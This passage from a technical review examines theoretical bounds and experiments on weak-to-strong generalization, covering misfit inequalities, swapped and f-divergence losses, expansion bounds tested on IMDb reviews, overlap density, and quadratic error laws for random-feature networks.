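Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drop convexity and realisability and accept a much weaker conclusion. For errors measured in KL divergence, they prove that

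$$|\text{err(student)} - \text{err(teacher)}| \;\le\; C_1\sqrt{\text{KL(teacher}\,\|\,\text{student)}}$$

Like the bound of the same form with a complexity term, this bound limits both improvement and deterioration. Standard training reduces the quantity under the square root, so successful training also lowers the limit on improvement.

The constant is large. If $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that any of the models gives to an answer, then $C_1 = (\sqrt2/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.01$, this is about 650, so a misfit of 0.01 nats would allow the two errors to differ by 65 nats, although neither can exceed 4.6 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between KL divergence and differences in probability, gives a constant of about 71 instead. The allowed difference is then about 7 nats, which is still more than 4.6, so the bound remains vacuous.

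Their second theorem concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average mismatch. For two classes, the theorem implies that

$$|\text{calibration error(student)} - \text{calibration error(teacher)}| \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-\text{KL(teacher}\,\|\,\text{student)}}}$$

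This bound has no unknown constant. With a misfit of 0.01 nats, the student's calibration error is within 0.10 of the teacher's, and with 0.1 nats it is within 0.31. In the paper's experiments, a GPT-2 teacher trained on true labels had a calibration error of 0.042, so even the tighter range would allow a student error of about 0.14, more than three times the teacher's.

In the experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia models had to pick the less harmful of two chatbot responses. The teacher's training set, the student's training set and the test set each had 4,000 pairs of responses. Better teachers produced more accurate students, and larger students tended to be less well calibrated. Yao and colleagues then trained students for more passes over the weak labels to make them imitate their teacher more closely. The students' accuracy fell and their calibration improved, both moving towards the teacher's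 values. GPT-2 XL's accuracy even fell below its teacher's 90.95%. The bounds allow this result, but they also allow the opposite one, so the experiment is not a severe test of them.

### Measured benefits of other losses

The swapped loss also has a practical benefit, because it penalises the student less for being confident when the teacher is less confident. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.99, the penalty is 0.31 nats with the swapped loss and 0.78 nats without the swap.

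In their paper on that loss, Yao and colleagues compared the two orders on six GPT-2 pairs and two preference tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness. Swapped KL beat standard KL in all 12 settings, and swapped cross-entropy matched or beat the standard version in 10. On harmlessness with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, swapped cross-entropy beat standard cross-entropy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. In two of the 12 GPT-2 settings, students trained with the swapped losses were less accurate than their teachers, so the theoretical guarantee did not always hold for accuracy.

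A later study from an overlapping group makes the advantage look less general. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues again compared the two cross-entropies on harmlessness and helpfulness, with GPT-2 and an older Qwen series:

| Task | Pairs in which swapped cross-entropy was better | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6 of 6 | +0.7 points |
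| Harmlessness | 1 of 6 | −0.3 points |

On harmlessness, the Qwen students lost 0.5 to 1.1 points with the swapped loss, whereas the Qwen2.5 students had gained. A possible reason is that teachers are much less reliable on helpfulness, where students reached 66% to 69%, than on harmlessness, where students reached 93% to 96%. Xu and colleagues argue that the swapped loss is most useful when the teacher is unsure. Consistent with this, losses that combine the two orders gave the best accuracy in every pair, once in a tie. The largest improvements over standard cross-entropy, about 3 points, were on helpfulness. The combined losses have additional settings to tune.

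KL divergence in either order is also an f-divergence, a measure that compares distributions $P$ and $Q$ by averaging a convex function of the ratio $P/Q$ over $Q$. Yao and colleagues tested six f-divergences as losses for GPT-2 models on the same two preference tasks. On ordinary weak labels, most did about as well as cross-entropy. When they inverted 10% to 40% of the labels, the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_i(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i})^2$, was the most robust and sometimes beat the next best loss by 3 points. Its advantage shrank when they added the confidence loss.

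The swapped KL loss also resists such noise. In a single run with 30% of the weak labels inverted, a GPT-2 Medium student reached 90.0% accuracy with this loss, compared with 81.7% for standard KL. But inverted labels are random errors, unlike a weak teacher's mistakes, so the small improvements on ordinary weak labels are better evidence for weak-to-strong learning than the large ones on corrupted labels.

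### Averaging over possible teachers

Xu and colleagues also change the theory by averaging over many repetitions of the whole procedure, with different training data and random seeds, instead of analysing one teacher and one student. Different teachers may then lead to the same student, so the theory uses the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced a given student. With KL divergence, this is an average of log-odds, as in the example with two inputs.

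If the student's prediction matches this average on every input, the expected gain equals the expected misfit exactly, even without convexity or realisability. For squared error, the misfit splits into two parts:

$$\text{misfit} = \text{distance}^2\text{ from student to average teacher} + \text{variance of the teachers}$$

The variance is the useful part because averaging removes errors that differ between teachers. The distance enters the bound as a penalty of $2\sqrt{\text{err(student)}}\times\text{distance}$. If the student's error is 1 and the squared distance is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement when the misfit is below 0.2.

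Nobody can compute the average teacher in practice, because that would require knowing every teacher that could have produced the student. If the student's weights identify its teacher exactly, the average contains only that teacher, and a student that matches it has zero gain, so a positive gain requires training to lose some information about the teacher. A large student trained on many labels may well retain enough information to identify its teacher.

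Xu and colleagues prove that the condition can hold in an example with a linear teacher, whose weights are random with variance $B$. The student, a linear layer on random features, trains on fewer examples than the teacher has weights. As the student grows, the misfit approaches $B(1-r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of examples to teacher weights, and the penalty approaches zero. With $B=1$ and $r=0.75$, the gain approaches 0.25.

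This example rigorously proves that the student improves on its teacher, but it is an odd model of learning from a teacher. The assumptions limit the systematic part of the teacher's weights, while the random part grows with the number of weights, so the teacher's labels become almost pure noise. A model that always outputs zero would have a gain of $B$, which is more than the student's. The gain is also larger when there are fewer weak labels. The student improves here by failing to learn the noise, and the example does not show whether the same mechanism can preserve a useful signal.

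Xu and colleagues approximate the average teacher with an ensemble of teachers fine-tuned on separate parts of the data. On Amazon Polarity, students of the ensemble had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher. Larger students benefited less from the ensemble, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that these students were already closer to the average teacher. But most of the students' loss was bias, the error that persists across repetitions, and averaging over teachers does not remove errors that the teachers share.

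### Whether a larger misfit is better

A student may also disagree with its teacher because it has learned nothing. Suppose a teacher always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. A student that outputs 0.5 on every question has a misfit of 0.51 nats and a gain of −0.37 nats. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem does not apply to this student, because it is not the member of its set closest to the teacher.

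The misfit in their bound is the smallest that any model in the student's set can achieve. Poor training raises the student's actual misfit above this minimum, as sampling noise does in regression, but the theorem does not imply any gain from the increase.

A student's confidence can also inflate the misfit. If a teacher gives its answers a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, a student that gives the same answers a probability of 0.99 has a misfit of 0.31 nats. The student is as accurate as the teacher, but its cross-entropy is 0.78 nats worse. Other things being equal, Xu and colleagues' bound favours confident students, but confidence helps only when it is justified.

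The misfit is therefore hard to interpret during training. It is usually large at the start, when the student has not yet learned the task, and would be zero after perfect imitation, when the gain is also zero. If the student overtakes its teacher, it does so between these two points. The longer training runs on harmlessness show that lowering the misfit can reduce accuracy, but raising it would not necessarily help, since stopping after the first few examples would also keep it high.

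In the GPT-2 experiments, larger students had a larger misfit, while in the example with the random linear teacher, the misfit falls as the student grows. Students improve on their teachers in both cases. A likely explanation for the GPT-2 results is that larger models have better representations, which make the teacher's errors harder to express and the truth easier to express. This would raise both the misfit and the student's gain over its teacher without either causing the other. Comparing students of different sizes cannot separate this explanation from a direct effect of misfit, because the representation also changes with size.

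## The expansion bound, tested on film reviews

The misfit theorems relate the student's gain to its distance from the teacher, but they do not explain why a good representation should make the teacher's errors hard to copy. Lang and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to classification. If a student treats similar inputs alike, it cannot copy a teacher's mistake on one input without also making mistakes on similar inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. Those mistakes raise its training error, so the student that fits the weak labels best may be one that corrects the teacher. The resulting bound requires the teacher's mistakes to have many correctly labelled neighbours, but it does not require a convex set of student functions or a student that can represent the truth.

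### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory starts from a neighbourhood, a rule that determines which inputs count as similar. The neighbours of a text could be its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose representations lie within some distance of its own. The rule only has to be symmetric, meaning that if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

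A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label. A single odd paraphrase can break this condition, so Lang and colleagues extend their results to students that are $\eta$-robust, meaning that a random neighbour gets a different label from the input with probability at most $\eta$. A student that changes its label for 2% of random neighbours on average is 0.1-robust on at least 80% of inputs. This extension requires the data to satisfy a stricter form of expansion, which does not depend on a few rare connections between inputs.

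Expansion concerns two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$. The data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(A,B)$ if, for every subset $U$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $B$,

$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid A) \;>\; c\,P(U\mid B)$$

The left-hand side is the share of $A$ that has a neighbour in $U$, and $P(U\mid B)$ is the share of $B$ that lies in $U$. To study corrections, we take one class, such as the negative reviews, and let $B$ be the examples the teacher labels correctly and $A$ those it labels wrongly. If $c$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.1, then for any half of the correctly labelled examples, more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones must have a neighbour in that half.

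The condition only has to hold for sets on which some possible student is both right and robust, so $c$ depends on the student's representation as well as on the data. The earlier bag-of-words student, which copies the rule about "incredible" and "horrible", isn't robust, because replacing "incredible" with a synonym changes the label it assigns.

### From neighbours to a bound

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of a class, $c$ is 0.8, and a robust student is right on 90% of the examples that the teacher labelled correctly. More than 72% of the teacher's mistakes are neighbours of those examples. The student gives these neighbours the same label, which is right because they belong to the same class. Its error is therefore at most $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.28 \times 0.2 = 0.136$, compared with the teacher's 0.20.

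In practice, the bound uses the misfit instead of the student's accuracy on correctly labelled examples. With two labels, and with $\alpha$ for the teacher's error and $d$ for the misfit,

$$\text{err(student)} = \alpha + d - 2 \times (\text{share of inputs on which the student corrects the teacher})$$

This is the earlier identity for binary classification in another form. If the share of corrections is zero, the error is $\alpha + d$, the upper limit from the triangle inequality. Expansion and robustness provide a lower limit on the corrections. In the main theorem of Lang and colleagues, the result is

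$$\text{err(student)} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the student is not robust. All the quantities refer to examples of one class that the teacher labelled. If $\rho$ is zero, the theorem guarantees an improvement whenever the misfit is below $1.5\,c\,\alpha$.

A larger misfit raises this limit but lowers the one in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. The two results are compatible. Expansion guarantees a certain number of corrections, so in the worst case any further disagreement with the teacher consists of new errors. But a robust student's misfit cannot fall to zero, because corrections are also disagreements. The misfit $d$ is measured on new inputs, so the bound allows a student to fit every weak label in training and still improve on the teacher.

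A second theorem covers examples that the teacher left unlabelled. If the student is wrong on a group of them, it is also wrong on their correctly labelled neighbours, and so disagrees with the teacher there. If it is right on a group, it disagrees with the teacher on their wrongly labelled neighbours. Both kinds of disagreement count towards the misfit, so a small misfit limits how many unlabelled examples the student can get wrong. With one value of $c$ for both kinds of neighbour, the limit is

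$$\text{err(student on unlabelled examples)} \;\le\; \max\left(q,\; \frac{d - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right) + \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho$$

where $\rho$ now refers to the unlabelled examples.

### Earlier results on co-training and self-training

The idea goes back to Blum and Mitchell (1998), who studied inputs with two parts in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. A web page, for example, has its own text and the text of the links that point to it. Suppose the teacher uses only the first part and the student only the second, and that the two parts are independent within each class. The teacher's errors then have no connection with anything the student can use. If the student's error is $e$, the two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

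$$d = e(1-\alpha) + (1-e)\alpha, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{d-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}$$

With a teacher error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.34, the student's error is 0.10. Lang and colleagues recover this formula as a special case with $c = 1$ and $q = 0$ by treating two inputs as neighbours if they share the part that the student uses.

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, analysed co-training with an expansion condition instead of full independence. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) applied expansion to deep networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their theorem requires sets of mislabelled examples to have neighbourhoods more than three times their size. If the factor is $c$, the student's error is at most $2/(c-1)$ times the teacher's, plus a term for inputs whose true label differs from that of a neighbour.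 With a factor of 5, the student's error is at most half the teacher's plus that term.

This theorem is hard to apply to a teacher that often abstains. It was designed for teachers that label everything, so an unlabelled example has to count as a mistake, and mistakes must make up less than a third of each class. The student must also minimise a loss that penalises it for labelling neighbours differently, and ordinary training does not use such a loss.

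### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested their bounds on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews with 25,000 training and 25,000 test examples, half positive and half negative. The teacher is the same keyword rule, except that when a review contains both words, it uses the more frequent one and abstains on ties. It labels only 6% of reviews. Among these, it is right on 89.5% of the negative reviews and 67.1% of the positive ones.

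The students were linear classifiers on fixed features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector. Each of five students trained on a different random 80% of the weakly labelled reviews, and the weak labels on the other 20% determined when to stop training. The students averaged 81.8% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

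A bag-of-words student reached 50.1%. It reproduced the teacher's labels exactly and classified all the remaining reviews as negative. Trained on true labels, the same kind of model reached 84.9%, only 4.5 points below the SentenceBERT classifier. This gap between the strong ceilings is far too small to explain the difference between the students.

To measure $c$, the researchers needed a correctly labelled neighbour for each review that the teacher got wrong. In one example, a negative review describes watching a film as "an incredible burden", and the teacher labels it positive because of the word "incredible". A paraphrasing model produces a version without "incredible" or "horrible", and GPT-4 then rewrites that version to include "horrible", which the teacher labels correctly. A classifier trained on true labels rejected paraphrases whose sentiment had changed.

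To estimate $c$, Lang and colleagues took the share of the teacher's mistakes for which the student gets the rewritten neighbour right, and divided it by the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. They used the lowest ratio among the five students, which was 0.848 for negative reviews and 0.497 for positive ones. The student's largest misfit was 0.12 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones.

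The table compares the bounds with the five students' errors. The main-text values are recalculated from the published measurements, and all the bounds leave out the term for non-robust examples.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Main-text bound | Appendix bound | Student's largest error | Student's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, negative | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Labelled, positive | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
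| Unlabelled, negative | none | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Unlabelled, positive | none | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

These bounds are far closer to the observed errors than earlier ones. The older limit of $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.39 for a teacher error of 0.11 and 0.88 for 0.33. It also counts every unlabelled review as an error, so the limit for the whole dataset is at least 0.94, while the students' average error was 0.18. Wei and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly because the teacher labels too few reviews. Even a version applied only to the labelled positive reviews would need an expansion of at least 0.49 from wrongly to correctly labelled examples, but the measured value was 0.32.

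Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption also fails here. On positive reviews, the misfit of 0.29 is smaller than the teacher's error of 0.33, so their formula would give the student a negative error. The student must have copied some of the teacher's mistakes, which the assumption rules out.

Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the class in which the student corrects its teacher from the one in which it does not. The evidence that it can identify the second class is thin. A bound of 0.37 on the student's error on positive reviews doesn't guarantee an improvement on the teacher's 0.33, but it doesn't predict failure either. The worst student had an error of 0.35 on these reviews, but the average was 0.31, slightly better than the teacher's.

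The result for labelled negative reviews is also less clear than it looks. The students' average error of 4.5% has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so at least one of the five must have had an error of just over 5%, which conflicts with a largest error of 4%. If both figures come from the same runs, the worst student was at or slightly above the bound. The average improvement over the teacher is still 6 points.

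### Why the appendix bounds are tighter

For labelled examples, the appendix version of the bound, without its robustness term, is

$$\text{err(student)} \;\le\; \frac{d - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}$$

This is the same as subtracting $2c'\alpha(1-\text{err})$ from the triangle inequality's $\alpha + d$. The number of corrections therefore grows with the student's accuracy. The main-text version replaces $c'(1-\text{err})$ with the fixed value $\tfrac34 c$, which simplifies the formula but usually loosens the bound. On positive reviews both quantities are about 0.37, so the bounds agree. On negative reviews they are 0.82 and 0.64, and the simpler bound is almost twice as high.

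The appendix version also has an easier precondition. In the main text, the share of examples on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust can be at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha+3c\alpha}{4}$$

For positive reviews this limit is 0.2905 and the misfit is 0.29, so the student can be non-robust on at most 0.05% of these reviews, which is less than one of the roughly 500 in the test set. The rounding error in the published misfit could be ten times this margin, so it is unclear whether the condition holds. The appendix version raises the limit to $1 - q - \alpha$, or $0.67 - q$. Even with $q$ at 0.25, the student could be non-robust on a further 13% of reviews. Lang and colleagues do not report their value of $q$.

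For unlabelled reviews, the appendix version separates the expansion towards correctly labelled examples, $c_1$, from the expansion towards wrongly labelled ones, $c_2$:

$$\frac{d - c_2\alpha}{c_1 - (c_1+c_2)\alpha}$$

The main-text version has to use the smaller of the two, so its limits are much higher. But on negative reviews, $c_1$ is 0.16 and $c_2$ is 0.98, so the numerator and denominator are both small differences between similar numbers. With the rounded inputs, the formula gives 0.35. Raising the misfit from 0.12 to 0.125, a change within rounding error, would increase this to 0.50, the error of random guessing. The published bound of 0.37 is therefore much less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

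### Estimates, not certificates

A valid bound needs the value of $c$ for the worst set that any student in the class could produce. Lang and colleagues know of no efficient way to find this set, so they looked at the sets produced by five trained students. A student outside this sample could have a lower $c$, which would make the real bound higher. Conversely, the procedure may underestimate expansion because it finds only one neighbour for each review.

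Their paper includes a theorem that bounds how far an estimate from a sample can exceed the true value. The bound is of order $\sqrt{\text{VC dimension}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of wrongly labelled reviews in this case. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features has a VC dimension of 769, and the teacher wrongly labels only about 100 negative and 160 positive reviews in the test set. The bound is therefore above 2 even without its constants, while $c$ cannot exceed 1. The theorem shows that enough data would settle the value of $c$, but this experiment had far too little.

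The missing robustness term could also matter. With the appendix formula, the bound for labelled negative reviews would stay below the teacher's error as long as the student was non-robust on less than about a quarter of them. But the experiment measured ordinary expansion, which is paired with the strictest form of robustness, where a review counts as non-robust if any possible paraphrase gets a different label. Lang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

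Estimating $c$ also requires true labels, both to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct answers and to find where the student is right. Those labels would give the student's error directly, as they would with Charikar and colleagues' rule for choosing teachers. The estimate also comes from the same students whose errors the bound is meant to limit, so a close match is less surprising. The experiment is better evidence that neighbours explain the corrections than that the theory can predict them.

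### Examples that mix easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes a more concrete account of where expansion comes from. Some inputs have an easy pattern that both models can use, some have a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some have both. A review that calls the acting "incredible" and also describes a gripping plot has both. The keyword "incredible" lets the teacher label the review correctly, and the student can learn from that label that a gripping plot indicates a positive review. It can then classify reviews that praise the plot without using the keyword. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density.

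Their theorem adapts the expansion bound to examples that have only the hard pattern. If the teacher's error on these is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{err(student)} \;\le\; d_{\text{hard}} + \varepsilon - 2c\,\varepsilon\,(1 - d_{\text{mixed}} - \rho)$$

Here $d_{\text{hard}}$ is the misfit on the hard examples, $d_{\text{mixed}}$ is the misfit on mixed examples that the teacher labelled correctly, and $\rho$ is the share of those mixed examples on which the student is not robust. As before, the bound subtracts twice the guaranteed corrections. Overlap density does not appear in the formula, although Shin and colleagues present the bound as showing that the benefit depends on it. The constant $c$ describes how well mixed examples connect to hard ones, not how many mixed examples there are. Their number matters separately, because it determines how much reliable data the student has for learning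 the hard pattern.

Real examples don't come labelled as easy, hard or mixed, so the researchers had to detect the groups. They treated examples on which the teacher had low confidence as hard. Of the rest, they classed an example as mixed if its features resembled those of a hard example, and as easy otherwise. This method requires no true labels. They then varied the share of mixed examples in the student's training set from 0% to 100% while keeping its size fixed.

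The language-model tests covered 19 datasets and used the same teacher and student as EleutherAI's replication, with only a linear layer trained. Student accuracy generally rose with the share of mixed examples. The student approached its strong ceiling on some datasets and only roughly matched its teacher on others. Where mixed examples were scarce or hard to detect, it could do worse. A second set of tests used hand-written labelling rules as the teacher on nine datasets, and many students also overtook the teacher as the share of mixed examples rose.

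More accurate weak labels are another possible explanation for these results. Across all 19 language datasets, the teacher had low confidence on about two thirds of the examples that the procedure classed as not mixed. Replacing those examples with mixed ones probably also made the weak labels more accurate. A student could improve for that reason alone, without learning any hard pattern from the mixed examples.

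Shin and colleagues separated the two effects using synthetic data with known easy and hard features, hiding the hard ones from the teacher. Adding mixed examples improved the student mainly on inputs with only the hard pattern. Adding easy examples, which the teacher labels reliably, did not help on those inputs, so accurate labels alone were not enough. Adding hard examples did not help either, because their labels were close to random. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the data to contain it.

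Shin and colleagues also used the detection procedure to choose between two data sources, one with 90% mixed examples and one with 10%. On datasets such as Amazon Polarity, students trained on the chosen data did better than students trained on random samples from both sources, but the researchers do not expect this improvement where mixed examples are rare or hard to identify. Overlap density can therefore help rank sources of training data before the student is trained. It does not give the size of the gain, which in their theorem depends on $c$, a quantity they did not measure on any of the datasets.

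## Exact error formulas for linear and random-feature models

The expansion bound covers any data that satisfy its condition, but it gives only an upper limit on the student's error, and its constant is hard to measure. Other theorists specify the inputs, the true function and both models in full, then derive an equation for the student's error. The equation predicts both the sign and the size of the gain, but it holds only for data like those assumed. For example, a formula derived for normally distributed inputs may not hold for film reviews.

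### Ridge regression and random features

Most of these calculations use linear regression, in which a model's output is a weighted sum of its features. Ridge regression picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. With plenty of data and uncorrelated features, it multiplies the weight on a feature of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 1, a feature with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. Ridge regression therefore relies on the features that vary most and nearly ignores the rest.

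In ridgeless regression, $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. A model with more weights than training examples can then fit the labels exactly in many ways, and ridgeless regression picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

A random-feature network has two layers. Each unit in the bottom layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using random weights that never change. It then applies a simple function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the top layer, which computes a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The network can compute non-linear functions of its input, but its output is linear in the trained weights, so the mathematics of regression still applies. Wider networks can represent more functions, so width is the measure of strength.

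In large models of this kind, the error hardly depends on which random weights or examples were drawn. It is close to a value, called a deterministic equivalent, that can be computed from the feature variances and the true function.

### Errors that the student filters out

In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), Dong, Li and colleagues study a teacher whose errors come from noise in its training labels. The student inherits these errors in the directions that its representation shares with the teacher's and reduces them in the other directions.

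For example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the teacher fits 100 features to 1,000 labels. Least squares adds an error of about 1/1,000 per feature, so the teacher's error is about 0.1. The student has 50 features, 20 of which it shares with the teacher, and the truth depends only on those 20. With unlimited weak labels, the student copies only the teacher's error on the shared features, so its own error is 0.02. The gain of 0.08 equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. With only 500 weak labels, the teacher's other 0.08 of error acts as noise in the student's labels. Fitting 50 weights to 500 labels adds about a tenth of that noise to the student's error, which becomes 0.028.

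Dong and colleagues use intrinsic dimension, the number of directions that fine-tuning effectively uses, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Their mechanism makes the overlap between two representations a plausible predictor of gains in practice. However, the mechanism removes errors due to noise but not those due to the teacher's limited abilities.

A student can also improve on a teacher that has the same features. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student trained with ridge regression can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too small. Suppose the target function has a weight of 1 on one feature of variance 9. The teacher has learned this weight correctly but has also put noisy weights of about ±0.3 on 100 irrelevant features of variance 0.1, which gives it an error of $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.3^2 =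 0.9$. A student with $\lambda = 1$ and unlimited weak labels shrinks the noisy weights by a factor of 11, which cuts their contribution to 0.007. It also shrinks the correct weight to 0.9, which adds an error of $9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$. Its total error is about 0.1. If the target had depended on the low-variance features, the same penalty would have shrunk useful weights.

### Fitting every wrong label

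A student can improve on its teacher even if it fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. Wu and Sahai (2025) analyse such students in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Overfitting is benign when a model reproduces all the errors in its training labels and still performs well on new inputs.

The one-step classifier from Nagarajan and Kolter's example, which adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels, shows how this is possible. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a million noise coordinates, and a random 30% have the wrong label. If all the labels were correct, the signal might contribute 50 to the correct answer's score. The wrong labels cancel part of this and leave $50 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 20$. On a training example, the classifier's weights also contain a copy of that example's noise, which contributes perhaps 100 towards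 the label the teacher gave. The noise from the other examples raises or lowers the score at random by about 3.

On a mislabelled training example, the wrong answer therefore scores higher by about 80. The classifier has no stored copy of a new input's noise, so the signal's contribution of 20 determines the prediction, which is almost always right. If the signal contributed 100 times less, accuracy on new inputs would be about 53%, although the classifier would still fit every training label. Wu and Sahai prove such a transition between successful generalisation and random guessing for ridgeless models in which the student's features are more expressive than the teacher's.

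The example depends on the teacher's errors being unrelated to the signal. If the errors followed a pattern as visible to the student as the signal, the student would learn that pattern too, and the overfitting would no longer be benign.

### Early stopping and the quadratic law

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares two random-feature networks that differ only in width. The narrow teacher trains on unlimited true labels, so its error comes only from its limited width. The student is wide enough to copy the teacher perfectly, and would do so if trained for long enough, so its advantage over the teacher comes from stopping early.

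Gradient descent learns some directions faster than others. If the student starts from zero and trains for time $t$, it learns a share $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of the teacher's component in direction $k$, where $\lambda_k$ now stands for the strength of that direction in the student's features. At $t=5$, the student has learned 99% of a component with strength 1 but only 5% of one with strength 0.01. If the truth lies only in the strong directions, everything the teacher outputs in the weak directions is error, and stopping training early keeps the student from learning most of that error.

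For example, suppose the true function is scaled so that its average square is 1, and the teacher's error is 0.1. If the teacher is the best fit within its own features, it reproduces the true function at 90% of its size. The missing 10% contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the teacher's error, and spurious components in other directions contribute the other 0.09. A student that copies the true component and none of the spurious ones has an error of 0.01, the square of its teacher's. With a ceiling error of zero, its PGR is $(0.1 - 0.01)/0.1$, or 90%.

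Medvedev and colleagues prove this quadratic law, up to logarithmic factors, for a network without ReLU whose inputs have a few strong directions and many weak ones. For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's approaches zero as the teacher gets wider. They also derive an exponent of 1.49, but this relies on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the error would be the same if the features were normally distributed with the same variances. PGR depends strongly on the exponent, as the table shows for a constant of 1 and a ceiling error of zero.

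| Teacher's error | Student's error, exponent 2 | PGR | Student's error, exponent 1.49 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.36 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.032 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.001 | 90% |

In simulations, the fitted exponent was 2.03 without ReLU and 1.85 with it, so the exponent of 1.49 is probably pessimistic. Medvedev and colleagues stopped training each student when its true error was lowest, which requires true labels.

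They also prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's, for any random-feature network and any stopping time, so no student of this kind can do much better than the quadratic law. The exact limit is stricter for poor teachers. A teacher with an error of 0.9, barely better than always answering zero, cannot produce a student with an error below 0.65. Even when labels pass through a chain of students, the students' error stays above a quarter of the square of the original teacher's.

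### Why language models need not follow the law

Under the law, PGR approaches 100% as the teacher improves, but Medvedev and colleagues point out that measured PGRs on language tasks do not. The law concerns squared error relative to the size of the true function, not the share of wrong answers, so strictly speaking it makes no prediction about the error rates in Goel and colleagues' runs. If we apply it to their averages anyway, squaring the teacher's error of 20.8% gives 4.3%, far below the student's measured 17.5% and even the strong ceiling's 13.7%.

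The law's assumptions are also far from the conditions in these experiments. It assumes that the truth lies in the directions the student learns first, and that the teacher's errors lie mostly in the others. But two language models pretrained on similar text may share misconceptions that the student learns as quickly as the truth. Training also has to stop at the right moment, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments, using the weak labels to decide when to stop recovered only about a third of the possible benefit.

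The constant in an error bound can matter as much as the exponent. Medvedev and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher's error stays above zero however wide the teacher is, as it does on language tasks. They guarantee that the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the teacher's. This bound is below the teacher's error only if the teacher's error is under 0.01.

### When the quadratic law holds

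*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the errors of the same teacher and student at every stopping time. The student's error is the sum of a squared bias, which falls during training as the student learns the truth, and a variance, which rises as it copies the teacher's spurious components. After unlimited training, the sum equals the teacher's error. For any true function, the student's error given by the formula is at least the square of the teacher's error.

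The true function determines whether the student reaches this limit. Oliveira and Paquette break functions on the sphere into spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine waves, whose degree measures how rapidly they vary. With $d$ input dimensions there are about $d^k$ harmonics of degree $k$, so the teacher needs more than about $d^k$ units to learn them. If the true function is a single harmonic of degree 2 and the teacher has $d^3$ units, the teacher's error is of order $1/d$. A student stopped at the right time has an error of order $1/d^2$, which is the quadratic law for ReLU networks that appeared only in simulations in the earlier paper.

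Functions that mix several degrees can break the law. Oliveira and Paquette add a small component of degree 4 to the one of degree 2:

| Teacher's width | Size of the degree-4 component | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d^3$ | of order $1/d$ | of order $1/d$ | of order $1/d$ |
| $d^5$ | of order $1/d^5$ | of order $1/d^3$ | of order $1/d^5$ |

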